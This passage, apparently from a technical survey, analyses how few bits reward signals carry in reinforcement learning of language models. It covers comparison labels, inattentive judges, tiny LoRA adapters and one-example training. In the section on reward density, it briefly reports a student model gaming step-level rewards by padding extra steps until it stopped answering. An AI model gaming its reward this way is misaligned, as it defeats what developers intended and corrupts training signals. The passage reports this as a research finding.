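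Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that no strategy for using pass/fail checks can do much better than plain guessing. After $n$ checks and a final guess, a student with no other help finds the right year among 1,024 with probability at most $(n+1)/1024$. By the entropy limit, ten checks could carry up to 10 bits, exactly the amount of information in the answer, but the student succeeds at most 1.1 per cent of the time. Each well-placed bit of outside information halves the options, so a 4-bit hint that narrows the year to 64 possibilities cuts the number of checks needed for certainty from 1,023 to 63.

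A small experiment on a personal blog, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, roughly matches these figures. Tiny networks had to memorise one value out of 10, 100 or 500. They needed 2 episodes in each case when told the answer. With a pass/fail reward they needed 19, 129 and 599, slightly more than random guessing with repeats would predict. A reward for getting close did worse, although it should have helped, as the nearer-guess judge does. It took 7,004 episodes with 10 options and had not worked after 10,000 with 100 or 500. The author attributes this to the network settling on answers that earn partial credit. These are toy networks, and the same author's attempt with language models mostly failed to train, so the result only illustrates that a richer signal doesn't help a student whose training method can't use it.

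Suppose the villages are replaced with 1,000 product codes, each with a check number from 0 to 1,023. The answers still take 10,000 bits to write out. But if the student already knows 16 formulas for check numbers and is unsure only which one applies, it lacks just 4 bits. It can try the formulas on a single code, as long as they all give different results there, and use the one that passes to compute all 1,000 answers. In an intermediate case, the student knows that the check number of code $n$ is the remainder when $un+v$ is divided by 1,024, but doesn't know the whole numbers $u$ and $v$. The check numbers of two consecutive codes are then enough to work out the rest.

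| What the student doesn't know | Bits | Answers to read | Nearer-guess comparisons | Pass/fail attempts, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 512,000 |
| Two numbers in a known formula | 20 | 2 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Which of 16 known formulas applies | 4 | 1 | 4 | about 8 |

So the amount that has to pass through the channel depends on what the student is unsure of, not on the length of the answers. A student that had never seen any of the formulas would need many more than 4 bits. The table also assumes that the student draws every possible conclusion from each label. Yueksel gave a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) the results of easier puzzles, which it could combine to solve a harder one. Within a fixed amount of training, the network used all of the information when the puzzles depended on 5 hidden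 bits and none of it when they depended on 11.

### What survives a small budget

If the channel can't carry everything, something has to be left out. Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing messages, gives the least error achievable with a given number of bits. Write $X$ for the truth, $\hat X$ for the student's version of it, and $d$ for a measure of how bad an error is. The fewest bits that keep the average error down to $D$ are

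$$R(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat X)$$

For the villages, let $d$ be 1 for a wrong year and 0 for the right one. To get a share $e$ of the years wrong, the student needs

$$R(e) = \log_2 1024 - h(e) - e\log_2 1023$$

bits per village, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes/no outcome. Getting 60 per cent of the years right takes about 5.03 bits per village, or 5,030 in all. Reading out 600 years in full would take 6,000. The saving of about 970 bits comes from leaving the student ignorant of which 600 of its answers are right. This is an ideal figure, which a sender can approach only by encoding a long list of facts together, and a checker that passes or fails one guess at a time can't do that.

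Some facts usually matter more than others. If 100 of the villages come up in 90 per cent of the questions, then 1,000 bits used on those villages give the student about 90 per cent accuracy, while the same bits used on 100 of the other villages give it about 1 per cent. A formula that gives every product code is even more useful per bit, because it takes only 4 bits, fewer than a single village needs. When few bits are available, the best student therefore keeps broad rules first, then common facts, and leaves out rare ones. A student trained on rewards doesn't allocate its bits this way. They go to the prompts the developers chose and to the problems it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

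Arumugam and Van Roy, in *Deciding What to Model* (2022), apply this reasoning to an agent learning to act in an unknown environment. In their example, an agent faces many tasks at once, with a maximum reward per step of 1 for the first, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Learning the thousandth task takes as much effort as learning the first, but its maximum reward is a thousandth as large, so an agent of limited capacity should stop somewhere along the list. Their algorithm finds the stopping point automatically. Before each episode, it computes the description of the environment that takes the fewest bits while still predicting the value of actions well enough, then acts as if that description were true.

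Their main theorem bounds the regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Over $K$ episodes of $L$ steps,

$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma K\, R(D)} + 2KL\sqrt{D}$$

Here $D$ is the squared error the agent tolerates in its predictions of value. The first term comes from learning the simplified description, and the second from the error that simplifying introduces. Per episode, only the first term shrinks as training goes on. If the agent can hold only a fixed number of bits, that number replaces $R(D)$, and $D$ becomes the smallest error achievable with that many bits.

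The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must start with accurate probabilities over possible environments and be able to compute the best compression of them. Arumugam and Van Roy also assume that a constant $\Gamma$ limits how much reward the agent may give up in an episode relative to what it learns there. They leave open how to run the algorithm on large problems. Their agent learns from everything it observes, whereas a student without tools learns only from its rewards. The theorem therefore supports the general idea that a limited learner should drop the details that matter least, but it doesn't predict what a language model will drop.

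### What comparisons leave undetermined

Choosing what to drop requires knowing how much each thing is worth, which comparisons show poorly. Some facts about the reward can't be learned from any number of comparisons.

The simplest information a student cannot recover from comparisons is the rewards' offset, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loss doesn't harm training, because the offset doesn't affect which student is best. The missing offset does matter for judging whether an answer is good in absolute terms. For example, a judge may correctly prefer 560 to 243 as an answer to the domino problem, but the label doesn't show that both are wrong.

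The size of the difference in reward between two answers is harder to recover than its direction. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data would reveal if there were an infinite amount of it. Choices from a judge who never errs reveal, in general, only the order of the answers. If the judge errs more often on close calls, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the mistakes make it possible to recover the sizes as well. Win rates of 73 and 88 per cent, for example, correspond to differences of about 1 and 2.

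The sizes of rewards matter, as well as their order, when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a careful approach always earns the same reward, while a bold one earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The careful approach is better if its reward is 2 and worse if its reward is 1. The three outcomes rank the same way in both cases, so a judge who only ranks outcomes can't tell which approach is better. Sizes also matter for recovering a teacher from its reward function. A student who knows only that 571 has the higher reward can infer only that the teacher gives 571 somewhere between just over 20 per cent of the time and almost always.

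Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, conclude that learning from comparisons can be only slightly harder than learning from rewards. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known family and that developers know the curve linking reward differences to the judge's choices, which must have some minimum slope. They prove that if the curve is unknown, or is a step so that the better answer always wins, the best behaviour can be impossible to identify even with only two candidates. Their method compares new attempts with one fixed attempt, repeats each comparison many times to measure how often the new attempt wins, and asks the judge only when the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. The number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the family of reward functions and the accuracy required, and doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

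Real preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out, so they don't show how often one answer would beat the other. A reward model can pool labels from similar pairs, but the result then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar. Even perfect frequencies may not measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two improvements about the same reward difference.

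Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only better-or-worse labels can always pick the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another makes small improvements in style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement only 0.2. The conflict arises only if no available model can make all three improvements, but such conflicts seem common in practice. When they tracked 100 held-out comparisons during DPO training, the loss on 27 of them ended up higher than at the start.

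Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 amounts, and each judgment took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the plain labels. This test favours the model trained on amounts, but it shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the other model didn't infer from the labels.

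Pooling labels from many people loses still more information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that identical comparison data can come from populations that would benefit from different answers. If everyone mildly prefers answer A, by 0.48 on the Bradley–Terry scale, A wins 62 per cent of comparisons. A also wins 62 per cent if 70 per cent of people prefer A by 2 and the rest prefer B by 6, but B then has the higher average value.

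### Judges who miss things

So far the judge has at least noticed the difference between the answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies what happens when people often don't. In this model, the probability that the judge prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(b+a\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the judge would see after weighing everything relevant. The number $a$ measures attention and can vary from one pair to the next. The number $b$ covers habits, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. The formula is inspired by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information, but Xing assumes it for the results rather than deriving it in full.

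A near-even split between two answers can then have two different causes. Two proofs may be almost equally good, with a difference of 0.2 that the judge sees clearly. Or one may have a fatal but subtle error, with a difference of 4 and an attention of only 0.05. The better proof wins 55 per cent of the time in both cases, and Bradley–Terry assigns both a small difference in quality. More labels don't distinguish the two cases, because Xing proves that any set of rewards would produce exactly the same data under some combination of attention and habits.

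Low attention increases the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better, even when the level of attention is known. For small differences, halving attention quadruples that number. At an attention of 0.05, it takes more than 80 labels to identify the sound proof with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

Xing's main theorem extends this to any number of possible reward functions. Suppose one of $M$ reward functions is the true one, all equally likely beforehand. Let $d_t$ be the most by which label $t$ could distinguish any two of them, measured as a KL divergence in natural logarithms. Then for any method of choosing questions and drawing conclusions,

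$$P(\text{error}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\sum_t d_t+\ln 2}{\ln M}$$

At low attention, $d_t$ is proportional to the square of $a$, so a few careful comparisons can be worth more than many careless ones. The binary search for a village's founding year took ten perfect comparisons to choose among 1,024 years. If the judge is so inattentive that its chance of getting any comparison right is at most 55 per cent, the theorem requires about 280 labels to reduce the chance of error to 10 per cent.

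Uneven attention from judges can also make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is truly better than B and B is better than C. Judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and A to C 60 per cent of the time, but they compare B and C more carefully and prefer B 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, and B has more than A. A student trained on that reward model would learn to favour B. No set of rewards fits all three percentages, because B's lead over C is too large for A to lead both by so little.

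Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could fit about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone. The excess was largest for programming prompts, where judging takes more effort. Inattention may not be the cause, because the votes mix different people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern. The effect was small. After a correction for noise, scoring each model with a single number lost about 0.0013 bits per comparison. A shared habit, such as preferring concise answers, could distort the scores far more without showing up in this test, because a consistent bias fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

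## How small a change to the weights reward training needs

If rewards carry few bits, a model shouldn't have to change much to store what it learns from them. Developers can test this by freezing the starting model and training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Reward training should work almost as well with a tiny adapter as with the whole model, but SFT on a large dataset should not, because the text contains more information than the adapter can store.

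The limit on bits makes it reasonable to predict that a small adapter is enough, but doesn't prove it. Anyone with the starting model, the training code, the problems and the random numbers could rebuild the final weights exactly from the list of rewards, which for 320,000 pass/fail rewards is a 40-kilobyte file. An adapter stores the change much more crudely, as numbers that combine with the existing weights. A change to billions of weights may not fit into a few million such numbers, even if it can be rebuilt from a short file, so only experiments can show whether the prediction holds.

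### How adapters get small

A typical weight matrix in a model with 8 billion weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes this matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The adapter's rank, $r$, is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column, with 8,192 numbers in total. The row sets the one direction in the matrix's input that the adapter responds to, and the column sets the only direction in which the adapter can change the output. Each additional rank adds another row and column. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter leaves the starting model unchanged when training begins.

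A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B still has about 3 million numbers. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go far lower. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size. TinyLoRA takes the largest pieces of $W$ (two, in the main experiments) and trains only a way of remixing them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

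$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the starting model's weights, and each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$, which many weight matrices can share. With full sharing, changing a single number can adjust the whole network.

### Rank 1 against full training

Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and compared each adapter with full training, which updates all the weights. They searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. This matters because the best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full training.

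For SFT, the company made one pass through Tulu 3, a dataset for following instructions, and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters improved along nearly the same curve as full training. Lower-rank ones kept up for a while and then improved less efficiently, and this happened sooner at smaller ranks. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 6 million bits at the 2 bits per number that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Memorising 6,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each would fill it, at about 1 bit per token.

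Reward training showed no such gap. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs. The company chose Llama because Alibaba's early training of its Qwen models includes data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what they learn from rewards. It then ran a larger test with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a bigger and mostly harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full training progressed almost identically, and with both methods the models began to backtrack and check their own work. *Tina* reports that a model with only 1.5 billion weights, trained with LoRA, was competitive with other reward-trained models built from the same starting model.

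The rewards in the MATH run could carry at most 320,000 bits, and a tighter estimate is 50,000. A rank-1 adapter has room for almost 20 times the first figure and about 120 times the second. The experiment is therefore consistent with one bit per episode but can't confirm it, because 10 bits per episode would also have fitted. On the same reasoning, Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits.

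### Training 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues gave training much less room to change the weights. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. With only 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes, the model reached 91 per cent on the test problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with 13 parameters reached 83 per cent. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95 per cent and SFT 84 per cent. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

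How much of the 91 per cent came from training is unclear. The paper's text puts the untrained model at 76 per cent, a gain of 15 points, but its results table lists 76.0 as the score of the smaller 3B model and 88.2 as that of the untrained 7B model. Measured from 88.2, the gain is about 3 points, and SFT with 13 numbers made the model about 5 points worse. The table takes its untrained scores from another group's evaluation, so different prompts or grading could explain part of the discrepancy. The gain was larger on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, where training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 78.2 for full training.

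The update also holds far fewer bits than the rewards that produced it could carry. The GSM8K run made three passes through the 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which gave 90,000 rewards carrying at most 90,000 bits. Since each problem has one right answer, its 12 attempts can reveal at most $\log_2 13$, or 3.7 bits, about it, which lowers the limit to about 28,000 bits. The adapter's 13 numbers hold 208 bits, less than 1 per cent of the lower limit. The small number of bits in rewards can therefore explain why 3 million numbers are enough, but not why 13 are. Most of what the rewards revealed, such as which answers to particular training problems were right, must have been unnecessary for solving new problems.

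Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT does badly at this size because a written solution doesn't mark which parts matter. Training treats every token as equally worth copying, and uses the adapter's few parameters to learn wording as well as method. With rewards, anything unrelated to success tends to average out over repeated attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the SFT model trained on solutions from an outside source while the reward-trained model trained on solutions it generated itself. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

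*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports independent tests of TinyLoRA on ten models. On the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which has had no instruction training, training four numbers with GRPO raised the MATH-500 score by 6.9 points. Training 256 numbers raised it by 16.9 points, and training 81 million with ordinary LoRA raised it by 28.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, adapters of up to four numbers added at most 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the 91 per cent result, had little left to gain on MATH-500, and even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the reward training that the Instruct models had already received. The full-training gain of 13.6 points in Morris and colleagues' table may therefore depend partly on how the untrained model was tested.

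Training so few numbers doesn't require gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which tests a setting of the adapter, counts how many of 256 problems the student solves, and uses the results so far to pick the next setting. On the Qwen2.5-7B base model, searching over four numbers added 10.3 points on MATH-500, compared with 6.9 for GRPO, so GRPO had not found the best values for those numbers.

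The search can also succeed on very few bits. One version directly optimized accuracy when the model always writes its most probable token, which GRPO can't optimize directly. Averaged over four models and adapters of up to four numbers, this version overtook GRPO's final accuracy on this measure after about 2,000 answers, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. With 256 answers per setting, 2,000 answers are enough to test about eight settings. Each setting's count of correct answers carries at most about 8 bits, so the search received at most about 64 bits from the checker. But GRPO had added only about 1 point on average, so the search had only a small gain to beat.

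### Guarantees from short updates

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the length of an update to prove a minimum accuracy on problems the student has never seen. There are only about $2^C$ different updates that take $C$ bits to write down. If $C$ is small compared with the number of training problems $m$, it is unlikely that any of these updates would do much better on the training problems than on new ones by luck. Leaving out some smaller terms, the guarantee is

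$$\text{accuracy on new problems} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on training problems} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}$$

The bound holds with 95 per cent confidence for new problems of the same kind as the training problems. For mathematics, with an update of 7,726 bits and 456,285 training problems, it subtracts about 7.7 percentage points from the training score.

The formula also shows why an ordinary LoRA update is too large to give a useful guarantee. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, the update must be only a few kilobytes for a useful guarantee with half a million problems, and a rank-1 adapter on a model of 4 billion weights is more than 500 times larger. An update 500 times as long as the mathematics update would subtract more than 170 points, leaving no guarantee.

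Zhu, Alur and Kang made separate short updates to Qwen3.5-4B for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For each, they first trained a rank-64 adapter on rewards to produce a teacher model. They then used on-policy distillation to train a TinyLoRA student with 3,984 numbers to match the teacher, rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. The updates ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 for database queries, all less than a kilobyte. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

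Training the TinyLoRA adapter directly on rewards, without the teacher, gave a guarantee about 15 per cent lower on average. In mathematics, the distilled student earned about 10 per cent more reward than the directly trained one after the same number of steps. Both adapters had 3,984 numbers, so capacity can't explain the difference. Direct reward training found worse values for those numbers, as GRPO did with four numbers on Qwen2.5-7B. Reward training therefore needs a larger adapter than the smallest one that could hold the ability.

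The update is short only for someone who already has Qwen3.5-4B. The count leaves out the model's 4 billion weights, the directions that TinyLoRA takes from them and the random matrices, because these are the same for every possible update. The guarantee still holds as long as the starting model doesn't depend on the training problems. Qwen3.5-4B may not meet this condition, since it came out in February 2026 and could have been trained on some of the older public datasets that the problems come from.

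### Whether adapter size measures learning

An adapter's capacity is only an upper limit on what the student stored in it. A 26-byte adapter can hold at most 208 bits, which is low enough to be a useful limit. A rank-1 adapter with room for 6 million bits might contain nearly that many or only a few hundred, and matching the accuracy of full training doesn't show which. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that two students learned the same things, because full training may change habits that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

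In a 2026 Stanford student report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis directly tested whether the rank a model needs depends on how many bits the training signal supplies. If it does, a model that receives a number for every token should need a larger adapter than one that receives a single reward per answer. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with both signals, and with a third that scored each reasoning step.

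| Signal | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| A score per step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| A number per token, from a teacher | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The starting model scored 37.5 per cent. Training on step scores later collapsed at every rank, because the student got more reward by writing extra steps and eventually stopped giving answers. Apart from this collapse, rank 1 did as well as full training, however dense the signal was.

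Gernitis concludes that the prediction about capacity is false, but the runs were too short to show this. Each covered 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, for a total of at most about 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly 1.1 million parameters and can store about 2.2 million bits, so even a signal of one full bit per token would only just have filled it. The experiment does show that a small adapter can be enough for a dense signal too, so a small adapter's success under plain rewards is poor evidence that those rewards carried few bits.

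The form of an update also depends on the training algorithm. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models and measured how evenly each update spread over the 16 available directions. GRPO concentrated the update in fewer directions as training went on, at every learning rate, while SFT spread it out at moderate learning rates.

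To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned SFT into GRPO one change at a time. Replacing the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers left the SFT pattern in place. Subtracting the average reward of each group of answers produced the GRPO pattern. The versions before and after this last change used the same answers and rewards, so their updates differed in form even though the checker gave both the same information. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that keeping a single direction of change per weight matrix preserves most of a reward-trained model's accuracy on MATH. Given Liu and colleagues' result, such a compact update may be due as much to the subtraction as to the small number of bits in the rewards.

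Adapters of the same size can also differ in how well they learn. Thinking Machines trained one adapter with about 250 million weights on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and another of about the same size on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward adapter learned better. Feed-forward adapters also did better in reward training on MATH, where limited adapter capacity is very unlikely to explain the difference.

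A larger adapter can do much worse than a smaller one. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems and got accuracies of 79.3 per cent at rank 1, 73.1 at rank 64 and 4.7 at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent any change that a rank-1 adapter can, so the failure must come from the training. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every rank, while Thinking Machines tuned it and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same starting model.

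Small adapters sometimes fail. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 12 types of adapter and concluded that reward training has an "expressivity floor", a size below which an adapter can't support it. Averaged over six mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-weight student model scored 40.5 per cent before reward training, 42.5 after training with ordinary rank-32 LoRA, and 40.7 after training with VeRA, which trains only scaling factors on fixed random matrices. They also report that rank-1 adapters do badly.

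Different conditions may explain why this result seems to contradict the success of rank 1 elsewhere. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods in their main comparison, which may have suited some adapters poorly. Their student models had also already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and even full training added only 4.4 points. That earlier training may have already made the improvements that fit into a very small update, leaving ones that need a larger update.

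The starting model makes the largest difference. Qwen3-8B reached 79.3 per cent on the hard DeepMath problems, while the best LoRA result on the same problems was 2.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3 per cent for Apertus 8B. Kazakov and Javat note that Qwen3 was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens and the other two on about 15 trillion, though the models also differ in other ways. The problems may also have been so hard for the two weaker models that they rarely earned a reward to learn from.

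GSM8K is easy enough to avoid that problem, but Morris and colleagues still found a gap between models. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. The problems and the checker were the same, so the number needed depends on the starting model as well as the task. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge, and that training changes only its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Llama might need more numbers because it knows less mathematics, or because the random directions TinyLoRA adjusts don't happen to bring out what it knows. The 26 bytes trained for Qwen would be useless in Llama because the directions they adjust come from Qwen's own weights.

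## Why a few bits can produce large gains

A few bits can greatly improve a model that already has a good strategy but rarely uses it. Suppose that in only one attempt out of 1,000, the starting model keeps track of the dominoes that lie across a cut. Training then only has to make the model use this strategy often, which takes little information.

### What it costs to select a strategy

Suppose the starting model uses a strategy in a share $p$ of its attempts, and we throw away every attempt that doesn't use it. Each remaining answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the starting model is exactly

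$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Identifying a strategy that the model uses in half of its attempts takes 1 bit, and identifying one it uses once in 1,000 attempts takes about 10. The strategy's name would have the same length in bits in a code that gives shorter names to more common strategies. If one strategy works on many problems, the student has to learn which one it is only once, as with the formula for the product codes.

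The number of bits needed to select a strategy grows slowly as the strategy gets rarer, but the number of attempts needed to find it grows fast. Selecting a strategy that the model uses once in a billion attempts would take only 30 bits, but the model would need about a billion attempts to produce it once. Selection is therefore practical for improving a strong starting model but hopeless for teaching a language from nothing.

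Best-of-$n$ sampling selects answers without any training. The student writes $n$ answers and a judge keeps the best. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that are worse than a given answer. For a single answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, if no two answers tie. Putting this density into the definition of KL divergence, with natural logarithms, gives

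$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 8$, this is 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. For $n = 1{,}000$, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits. The judge's choice carries up to 3 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second. The difference is information about the rejected answers, which are likely to be somewhat worse than average.

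Many answers tie under a pass/fail checker, which makes the divergence even smaller. A student that solves the domino problem on one attempt in five has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. Keeping a passing answer whenever there is one raises accuracy from 20 to 83 per cent but moves the distribution of answers by only 1.3 bits. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much information a student has received.

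### Bits about success and bits about wording

A 1,000-token solution to the domino problem contains roughly 1,000 bits, but the idea the model is missing may account for only ten of them. Most of the rest concern wording. A reward provides a single bit, which indicates whether the model's attempt succeeded. This could explain how rewards can produce clear gains within tens of training steps despite supplying thousands of times fewer bits than text.

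Morris and colleagues argue that anything irrelevant to success averages out over repeated attempts. Suppose, for example, that a student draws a diagram in half its attempts and passes 40 per cent of the time with one and 20 per cent without. It also starts half its attempts, independently, with "Let's", which makes no difference. A feature's covariance with the reward determines how strongly training favours it. This covariance is 0.05 for the diagram and zero for "Let's". An estimate from 100 attempts is typically off by about 0.023, so the diagram's effect barely stands out from the noise. With 10,000 attempts the error falls to 0.0023, and the effect is clear.

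A reward can also reinforce features that don't contribute to success. When a passing attempt contains both a relevant and an irrelevant feature, the update reinforces both, and only repeated attempts can separate them. Some irrelevant features never cancel out because they correlate with success. If the model tends to write more when it is on the right track, for example, training will favour longer answers whether or not the extra length helps.

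Supporters of the argument add that SFT on a student's own successful answers does worse than policy gradient. Since the text and the checker are the same in both cases, they conclude that the advantage must come from the training objective. But the two objectives are closer than this suggests. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no average subtracted, a policy gradient ignores failures and makes every token of each success more likely, exactly as SFT does. If $p$ is the pass rate on a problem,

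$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,r=1\big]$$

The left side is the average policy-gradient update, and the right side is $p$ times the average SFT update on successes. So on fresh answers, both methods move the student in the same average direction on each problem. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, doesn't change that direction.

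Subtracting the average reward changes only the noise in the updates. At a pass rate of 0.9, SFT trains at full strength on nine answers in ten, although the student hardly needs to change. With the average subtracted, each pass gets an advantage of 0.1 and each failure −0.9, which lowers the mean square from 0.9 to 0.09. At a pass rate of 1/100, the subtraction makes almost no difference. SFT is also noisier if it reuses the same saved answers many times, because the effects of their accidental wording don't average out. Policy gradient should therefore outperform SFT most on problems the student usually solves, and when SFT uses a fixed set of answers.

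The experiments on small adapters don't settle how large this advantage is. Morris and colleagues used outside solutions for SFT. Liu and colleagues used the model's own solutions, but they compared the shape of the updates.

### Training on a single problem

If rewards mostly select from what the student can already do, a very small set of problems might be enough to produce large gains. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, repeatedly on one problem. The problem gives the pressure of the wind on a sail and asks for the wind's speed. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the answer key had 12.8.

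The model made 1,024 attempts at this problem in every training step. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 72.8 per cent, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.0. Training on a geometry problem instead gave slightly higher scores of 73.6 and 35.7. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included both gave 73.6 and 35.9.

The answer key can have contributed almost nothing to this gain. Before training, the student already answered 12.8 in 6.3 per cent of its attempts, so learning that this was the wanted answer took only 4 bits. By step 100 it gave that answer nearly every time, but its average test score later rose by another 3.4 points. By step 1,860 its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to the test problems were still readable, and 74 per cent of those on MATH-500 were right.

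The choice of problem didn't matter much either. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer in the key and one was too hard. The student almost never earned a reward on either, but it still gained 18 and 9 points.

Much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer in the required format. The untrained model put a final answer in the required box on 60 per cent of MATH-500 problems, and about 40 per cent of its responses ended in repetition. A reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 29.0 points to 65.0 per cent, compared with the 37.6 points that the geometry problem added. When a language model judged the untrained model's responses without regard to boxes, it found hardly any additional correct answers, so the improvement involved more than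 moving finished answers into boxes.

Wang and colleagues also changed the answer key for the sail problem and kept everything else the same. The table gives the best MATH-500 score in each run.

| Answer in the key | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8 (the original) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the student sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929725 (the student never gives it) | 64.4% |

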